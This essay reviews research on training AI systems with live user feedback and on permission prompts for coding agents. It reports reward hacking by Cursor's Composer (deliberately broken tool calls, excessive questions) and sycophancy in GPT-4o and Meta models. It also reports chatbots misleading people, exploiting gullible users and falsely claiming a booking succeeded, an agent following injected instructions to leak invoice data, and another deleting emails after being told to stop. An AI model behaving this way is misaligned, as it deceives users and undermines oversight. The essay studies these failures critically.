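The formula averages over choices made by the current model, so Cursor needs on-policy data and has to send each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues note that most other companies train on fixed data sets or paid labels and release a model every few months. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that also compares the new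 model's acceptance rate with the old one's before release.

Programmers can judge only the suggestions the model shows them. If the model wrongly treats a useful kind of suggestion as not worth showing, it shows nothing and earns a reward of 0. Nobody corrects the mistake unless randomness in the model's choices occasionally produces that suggestion anyway. An active learner would deliberately request feedback on doubtful cases, but Tab's reward gives no credit for what the model might learn from that feedback.

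The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, the number they rejected would have fallen from 70 to about 49.

This is close to what the model was rewarded for, so it shows that the training worked, but not that programmers finished sooner or wrote better code. A gain of this size may not require live reactions. GitHub used a large language model as the grader when training its own edit-prediction model, and one release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. But the two companies started from different models, so the figures do not show which method is better.

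### What an acceptance leaves out

A reward for acceptance favours short suggestions. Suppose the right edit has five lines, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each line right, independently of the others. The whole edit is right 59% of the time and earns 0.34 on average under the simplified reward. Suggesting only the first line earns 0.65 on average, and the model can then earn more by suggesting the second. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

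Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with data from Copilot. They trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to rank partial solutions to 164 programming problems, from the first word or symbol up to the complete answer. When the prompt included a line or more of the solution, the top-ranked partial solution ended within the first fifth of the answer for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was just the first word or symbol. Part of the bias may come from the training data, since Copilot may have tended to show short suggestions.

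GitHub came to a similar conclusion about Copilot. Its *The road to better completions* acknowledges that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then padded its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

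A rejection can also depend more on the programmer than on the code. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they were doing at each point, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. A model predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy when given these labels and 62% without them. Cursor cannot observe most of this activity. For example, a programmer who gets an idea from a suggestion but types a different version has rejected something useful.

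### Retraining an agent every five hours

Composer can read and edit files, run commands and search a project, so one request may lead to many actions. Companies usually train such agents on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for a version of Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes detect that its environment is simulated, and that it behaves differently there.

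Cursor therefore adds training on live use. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's work with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious declines before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data wholly or almost wholly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is still noisy and that progress requires large batches.

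Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and they give no margins of error. The shorter delay may also have caused some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

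### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer uses a tool, such as one that opens a file, by writing a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

The arithmetic of training is enough to explain these broken calls, which Jackson and colleagues call deliberate. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1, and that a proper attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time. The attempt then earns −0.6 on average. A discarded example changes no weights, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Training therefore makes proper attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Cursor had chosen to give Tab a reward of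 0 for making no suggestion, but in Composer it had, in effect, given broken calls the same reward by accident. The company fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

In the other failure, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a correction, Composer's rate of editing fell steeply.

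Jackson and colleagues do not explain the quirk, but a reward that ignores the time and patience users spend answering questions would have this effect. Suppose a right edit is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and the agent has a 60% chance of being right. One question raises that chance to 90% and the edit's expected value from 0.2 to 0.8. A second question raises the chance to 95% and the value to 0.9. If the reward deducts 0.2 for each answer the user has to give, the first question is worth asking and the second is not. Without that deduction, the second is worth asking too, and so is every later question that helps at all.

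In active learning, the developer fixes the query strategy, and the learner gets no reward for asking. For Composer, training can make asking more or less common. The agent may then ask because the request was unclear, or just because an edit would have put its score at risk, and the user cannot tell which. A reward that penalized questions too heavily would instead make the agent guess when it should ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in almost 18,000 recorded sessions with several coding agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Code. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, and users objected to their work in 45.7% of turns.

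### Whether users expose the tricks

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that real users make it harder for hacks to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will complain, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition produces a better model.

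That last claim holds only if its condition is met, and in both failures it wasn't. The questions are the more telling case, because users must have seen more and more of them, yet any annoyance they felt did not correct the reward. Cursor had to find the problem itself, by monitoring how often Composer edited code for live users, and then change the reward.

Users are unlikely to report a fault they have not noticed. Baumann and colleagues found that 56% of the agents' code ended up in commits, the saved versions of a project, when people and agents wrote the code together, and 65% when the agent wrote practically all of it. But according to an automatic scanner, the code from those last sessions had about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues say that the higher share may reflect better code or less scrutiny. If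 the reason is less scrutiny, rewarding edits that persist would favour code that people checked less carefully.

The evidence on security is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from agents and people. No class of vulnerability was significantly more common in the agents' requests, and passwords or keys left in the code were less common. That study counted requests containing each fault, while Baumann and colleagues counted faults per line, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

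*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that harm can appear late. It tracked faults from 302,600 AI-written commits and found that 22.7% of the faults were still present in the latest version of the code. Most were matters of style and maintenance, but some broke programs. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The error stayed in the project for more than three weeks, long enough for about 100 of Composer's training cycles. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

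Some problems take months to appear and can't be traced to a single edit. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but a 30% rise in warnings from automatic checks and a 41% rise in code complexity persisted, and the study found that these slowed later work. It shows that a reward based on the first hour, or even the first month, could count such a project as a success. It does not measure the effect of live training, because the projects adopted Cursor before the company announced either training system.

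In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team is more pessimistic than Cursor, calling reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained training on an imperfect measure. But on coding tasks scored by automatic tests, the team cut the share solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56% by filtering out bad tasks and monitoring the agent's behaviour. Such fixes can evidently achieve a lot, at least against tricks that developers know how to recognise.

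### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from the user. They argue that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But it is hard to tell which of the agent's actions made the result good or bad. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) studies tasks in which an agent takes from 10 to more than 200 turns and gets one outcome at the end. The paper gives the learner a prediction for each option at every turn, so that it has some guidance before the outcome arrives.

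Many tasks never produce a usable outcome. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided real conversations with a coding agent into 151,837 pieces of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's message that it had finished. For only 4% of these pieces could they measure how much of the code survived. To make use of the rest, they had a language model check every piece for 24 features, such as skipped tests or a frustrated user, and trained a critic to predict both these features and code survival.

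When comparing one piece of work whose code fully survived with one whose code did not, the critic ranked the first higher 69% of the time. A critic trained only on standard benchmark tasks did so 45% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Passing automatic tests is therefore a poor guide to what programmers keep. The critic was less useful for picking training examples. A model trained on the examples it picked solved 239 of 500 benchmark tasks, up from 233 before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training instead on work whose code had survived raised the number to 252.

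Users' next messages are a more plentiful signal. The Qwen team had a language model label the replies that the company's senior engineers sent to a coding assistant in 125,528 conversations. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied users usually just move on to the next job. The labelling model also recorded whether each complaint was fair.

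Discarding the work that drew complaints made training worse, because even criticised work contains a good deal of sound code. Discarding broken tool calls had also made training worse for Composer, but for a different reason. A model trained to imitate the stored conversations solved 41.8% of benchmark tasks when all the work counted equally and 37.2% when the criticised parts were given no weight. The best method kept the criticised parts and trained the model to make them less likely and the praised parts more likely. On a private set of coding tasks, this method had a success rate of 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation.

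Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July 2026) announced a model trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' exchanges with agents. For difficult problems, however, it describes reinforcement learning in constructed environments, where engineers specified in advance how to verify a solution.

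## Thumbs-up and love reactions as rewards for chatbots

Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's advice about a quarrel may never learn whether the advice was good, unlike a programmer who accepts bad code, who often finds out when the program fails. The thumbs-up therefore mostly records how the reply felt. Companies have trained chatbots on such reactions anyway, because users supply them for free and in large numbers.

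### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the update had made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

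To see how an extra reward can do this, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary reward gives an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.6. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.2, the totals are 0.66 and 0.62, and training favours the honest reply. At a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.75 and 0.80, and training favours the flattering one, although the primary reward hasn't changed. OpenAI's account gives no weights and describes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs reward from that of the other changes, so its explanation is an informed judgement.

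Before release, the update generally did well on offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

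Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good numbers and released the update, a decision it now describes as the wrong call.

The problem was clear after two days of monitoring, and late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality, even when trials with users look good. It also planned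 to let volunteers try some versions early.

Sycophancy is still common in newer models. *FIGS* (2026) tested several in long conversations with a simulated user and found sycophancy in about 40% of scenarios for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios test specifically for sycophancy, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. The results also do not show how much of the sycophancy comes from user feedback.

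### Rewarding love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured what happens when a chatbot trains on the hearts that people can add to replies from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to use the chatbot the following week.

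Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier updates of the chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts.

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

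| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The 28% gain means roughly 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is only just statistically significant. In offline tests, both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules slightly more often than the baseline.

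People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model therefore learned to end conversations. In one case it answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you", and the version that gave hearts the most weight answered repeated gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, had instead learned to ask too many.

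The goodbyes can explain only a little of the gain in hearts. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of replies containing it from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to total hearts. Much of the rest probably came from the more positive, bubbly tone that Han and colleagues noticed, since hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is much harder to notice that a warmer tone has made a mediocre answer more likeable than to count misplaced goodbyes, and the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

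Han and colleagues added a reply's predicted heart score to its helpfulness score, which allows a likeable reply to make up for being unhelpful. They suggest instead rewarding predicted hearts only when the reply is also helpful enough.

### Signals for ranking only

A second team at Meta decided against using such signals as direct rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies. The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a new message within ten minutes, and found several biases in them.

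Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but give one to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over clarifying questions. Thumbs also tend to come at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, which rewards flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model can predict reactions well from the type of task alone. The user's mood earlier in the conversation also affects the prediction too much, whatever the last reply contains.

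Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. On conversations from users, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long trial, the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the regularity of use hardly changed. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, in which training pushes a model towards replies that the reward model cannot score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The failure is good evidence against training too hard on a learned reward, but weaker evidence against thumbs in particular, because they do not trace the failure to thumbs.

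The team still uses two of the signals, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation, to rank candidates. For each prompt, a model writes several replies, a program scores them, and the team adds the best one to the training set if its score is high enough. User signals can therefore affect which reply is chosen, but the reinforcement learning that follows does not optimize for them.

Ranking alone does not make a signal safe. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies, repeating this for about 10,000 steps, and their model still learned to say goodbye. Nie and colleagues rebuild their training set once for each version. They also combine the user signals with the annotators' preferences, which probably matters more. Their final test still measures user behaviour, so it would not detect flattery that keeps people chatting.

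### Who clicks, and what the click refers to

User reactions can be misleading because the people who react aren't typical users, because they are reacting to something other than the reply, or because they mistake a pleasing reply for a good one. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system that looked 34% satisfactory from its ratings, against an estimated true figure of 83%. Ordinary user behaviour can produce a gap this large. At 83% true satisfaction, if 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied ones click, 1,000 replies bring about 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, so 34% of the ratings are positive.

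Morandi and Viswanathan correct for this by grouping conversations by topic and weighting each topic by its actual share of the traffic. But the same clicks could come from a bad system whose users are all equally likely to respond, or from a good one whose unhappy users respond more often. The method therefore needs outside information about how response rates vary. In tests with simulated feedback, estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points with this information and by 22 to 33 without it.

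Training can tolerate some of this bias. If dissatisfied users were always ten times as likely to click, every reply would get worse ratings, but the better of two replies would still be rated higher. The bias harms training when some kinds of reply attract more reactions than others of the same quality. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this problem and adds that the lack of a reaction does not mean dislike. Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as a negative example, so a correct answer about tax, which few people would give a heart, counted the same as a bad one.

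Collecting reactions from more users would not help when the reactions are about something other than the quality of the reply. Even if everybody reacted, many of the hearts would still go to goodbyes. Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn from separately rated replies instead of pairs, and it lost only about 3% in accuracy. However, they made the ratings by splitting up a public set of comparisons in which people chose between two final replies. The test shows that rating replies separately does little harm, but it does not cover hearts that are about the whole conversation. Letting users choose between two replies to the same message would solve much of this problem, since the topic, history and mood would be the same for both.

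### Convincing without being correct

Comparing replies does not help when people prefer the wrong one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using stand-ins for human judgement as the reward. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

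After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, but its accuracy barely improved. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and wrote programs that were harder to read.

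Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the first task. The program cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. Because the model could not learn to answer correctly, it could gain reward only by making its answers sound correct. When they gave both models the full stories, used a newer model to answer the questions and had it reason first, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again, the newer model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

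The replication covered only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen's team defends the set-up as realistic because many companies have to shorten texts and busy people cannot check long articles. This argument only weakly supports the original claim about standard training, since developers would normally make sure that the model can see the story. It applies better to thumbs-up clicks, because chatbot users often have nothing to check an answer against.

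A fully informed judge can also reward wrong answers if it is not skilled enough. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the full solution. As training went on, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The critic needed a word limit because it otherwise learned to win by writing at length. These judges were models, so the result is only an analogy for human users.

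*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides some direct evidence about people. Participants were paid extra for correct judgements, yet those who saw a model's reasoning or its after-the-fact explanation accepted more of its answers as correct. Lies may become easier to catch as training goes on. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained to persuade produced increasingly obvious fabrications, though they also became worse at recognising fabrications.

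Even if most users judge well, a chatbot can learn to exploit the few who do not. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs ratings from simulated users. When only 2% of the users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while it treated the others properly. A trial that averages over all users would barely detect this behaviour. In another task, where users could not see that a booking tool had failed, the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

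### Failures that users report

User signals are still worth collecting, because users run into failures that paid raters may never see. Nie and colleagues found in live traffic that their model was replying in English to people who wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model favoured English replies. The team used new examples drawn from these failures, and extra comparisons to correct the reward model, to cut the error from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. OpenAI also monitored user feedback in the two days before it withdrew its update.

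Written complaints are more useful than clicks because users can say what went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. With feedback, a large model resolved 89% of the problems in real conversations, compared with 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without. An AI judge often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred it in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Replacing users with an AI judge would therefore lose some of what users report.

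The figures for real conversations are less certain than they look. A revision counted as successful if it addressed the complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint, and the automatic check agreed poorly with a human one (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) on replies into which the researchers had inserted known errors. Feedback still raised the share of these errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one.

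Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to filter out complaints that applied only to the user who made them. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. Only 48% of the complaints contained something that should change the reply for all users.

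## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what an approval tells the system

A user gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up after reading it, but answers a permission prompt before the agent acts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined ask for approval this way. They note that a single job, such as restructuring the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of prompts.

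### What the user can answer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it stops for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. Some commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the command "npm test" with the description "Run the test suite". The user can answer yes, no, or yes with an instruction not to ask again about commands that start with "npm test". Another option approves the command and switches to a mode with fewer prompts.

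A plain yes covers one command. "Don't ask again" creates a rule that also applies to later sessions in the same project, so the user approves every command that matches it, most of which they have not seen. Refusing without a comment normally stops the agent's work. If the user adds a comment, such as "use the test database", the refusal works more like a correction, because the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues.

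Claude Code can also draw up a plan before it edits the program. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work, approve it but review each edit, or ask for changes. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

Commands are often harder to judge than plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 user reports it analysed, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In another 80 or so, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

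### One dangerous command

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An automated check now replaces most prompts by default.

The 97% covers only prompts that people had not already switched off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point chosen "don't ask again" for a command or used a mode that skips the prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The figure therefore leaves out many of the commands users trusted most and many decisions by the users least willing to answer prompts.

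The difference between prompts and plans is only weak evidence that people approve prompts without reading them. A plan has many parts, and a user who dislikes one can reject the whole plan and ask for a revision. A prompt to run a test contains much less to dislike.

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

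The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue probably explains some of the fall, since people also stop noticing security warnings they see repeatedly, but the study does not separate the two explanations. Anthropic published these results to support a change in its default, which gave it a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of manual review.

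Most real commands are less clear-cut than the planted ones. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who judged 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky, with a kappa of 0.52. So for many prompts, nobody can say for certain whether an approval was a mistake.

### How much a yes can convey

Entropy, which Settles used to rank questions, also sets a limit on how much an answer can convey. If people say yes 97% of the time, the limit is

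$$-0.97 \log_2 0.97 - 0.03 \log_2 0.03 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

A plan review, with 61% approvals, can carry up to 0.96 bits, or about five times as much. Both figures are averages and upper limits. Some of the variation in people's answers comes from haste or mood rather than the action.

The amount that an answer conveys about danger is far smaller. Suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous, and that people approve 86.4% of those, as the testers did, and 97% of the rest. After a yes, the probability that the command is dangerous is

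$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.864}{0.01 \times 0.864 + 0.99 \times 0.97} \approx 0.0089$$

The approval lowers the estimated probability that the command is dangerous only slightly, from 1% to 0.89%. A refusal raises it to 4.4%, so about 22 of every 23 refused commands would still be harmless. On average, an answer provides about 0.0015 bits of information about whether the command is dangerous, less than a hundredth of the limit.

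This calculation is only illustrative, because its rates come from different groups. The 86.4% comes from paid testers who saw planted commands, while the 97% comes from ordinary users answering all kinds of prompts. The 1% is an assumption. The table repeats the calculation for testers late in a session and for an imaginary careful reviewer who refuses 90% of dangerous commands. All three cases use the 97% approval rate for harmless commands.

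| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | All commands approved | Chance of danger after a yes | Chance of danger after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester | 13.6% | 96.9% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 97.0% | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Careful reviewer | 90% | 96.1% | 0.10% | 23% |

If a developer used the average tester's approvals as training labels for "safe", about 99.1% of the labels would be correct, compared with 99% if the developer labelled every command "safe" without asking anybody. The careful reviewer's approvals would contain about a ninth as many dangerous commands as the average tester's.

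### When most actions are fine

A high approval rate may simply mean that most of the agent's proposals are fine. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 99% of commands were harmless, a user who judged danger perfectly and had no other objections would approve 99% of them, more than real users do. In the table, the approval rates of the careful reviewer and the tired tester differ by less than one percentage point. The 97% approval rate therefore cannot show whether people read the prompts.

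Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. An earlier report on Claude Code put it at 93%. A rise to 97% could mean that the agent proposes better commands, that people read less before approving, or that the two figures cover different users.

The planted commands are much better evidence, because Anthropic chose them to be dangerous and most testers approved them anyway. Although the objection explains why people usually approve commands, it doesn't explain why they approved these dangerous ones.

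Users may also control Claude Code by interrupting it or objecting to its finished work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, in which users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues recorded, open-source developers interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and objected to its finished work far more often.

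A command may already have deleted data or sent it to someone else by the time a user steps in. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### Prompts that show consequences

A user may approve a harmful action because the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so a prompt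 that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

In an experiment published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment came from the full invoice data.

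| Content of the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Overall, unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 requests to 29, a drop that is probably too large to be chance, even with only 20 people per prompt. The benefit of stating the consequence is much less certain. Compared with the log, it lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8) and legitimate approvals by an estimated 1.7 points (95% interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5). Across all four prompts, legitimate approvals fell by only seven requests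 out of 120, which could also be chance.

Stating the consequence seemed to save volunteers time compared with the log, though they found both versions much more demanding than the short description. It didn't help them catch violations that depended on a combination of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

People have good reason to stay alert when every other request is unsafe. Unsafe requests are rare in real work, and Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main risk there. They describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

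Even if people stayed as alert as the volunteers, detailed prompts would slow down routine work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved requests at the rates in the table. With the version that states the consequence, people would refuse about three more unsafe requests than with the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones, if that difference is real, and spend nearly five more hours reading. Such prompts therefore make more sense for the few actions that could do serious harm.

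*Oversight Has a Capacity* makes a related argument by comparing two imaginary systems, one that asks its reviewer about five actions a day and one that asks about 500. The second system's reviewer may be approving automatically by the time a malicious action appears, even though most people expect that system to be safer. A prompt about a harmless action uses attention that the reviewer may need later.

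### Rules that postpone the decision

People can also reduce prompts by setting rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

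One group approved or denied all 18 actions. In another, a model allowed eight actions and left the participant to decide on the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task. The third group wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they told the assistant to go ahead, to ask, or never to do it.

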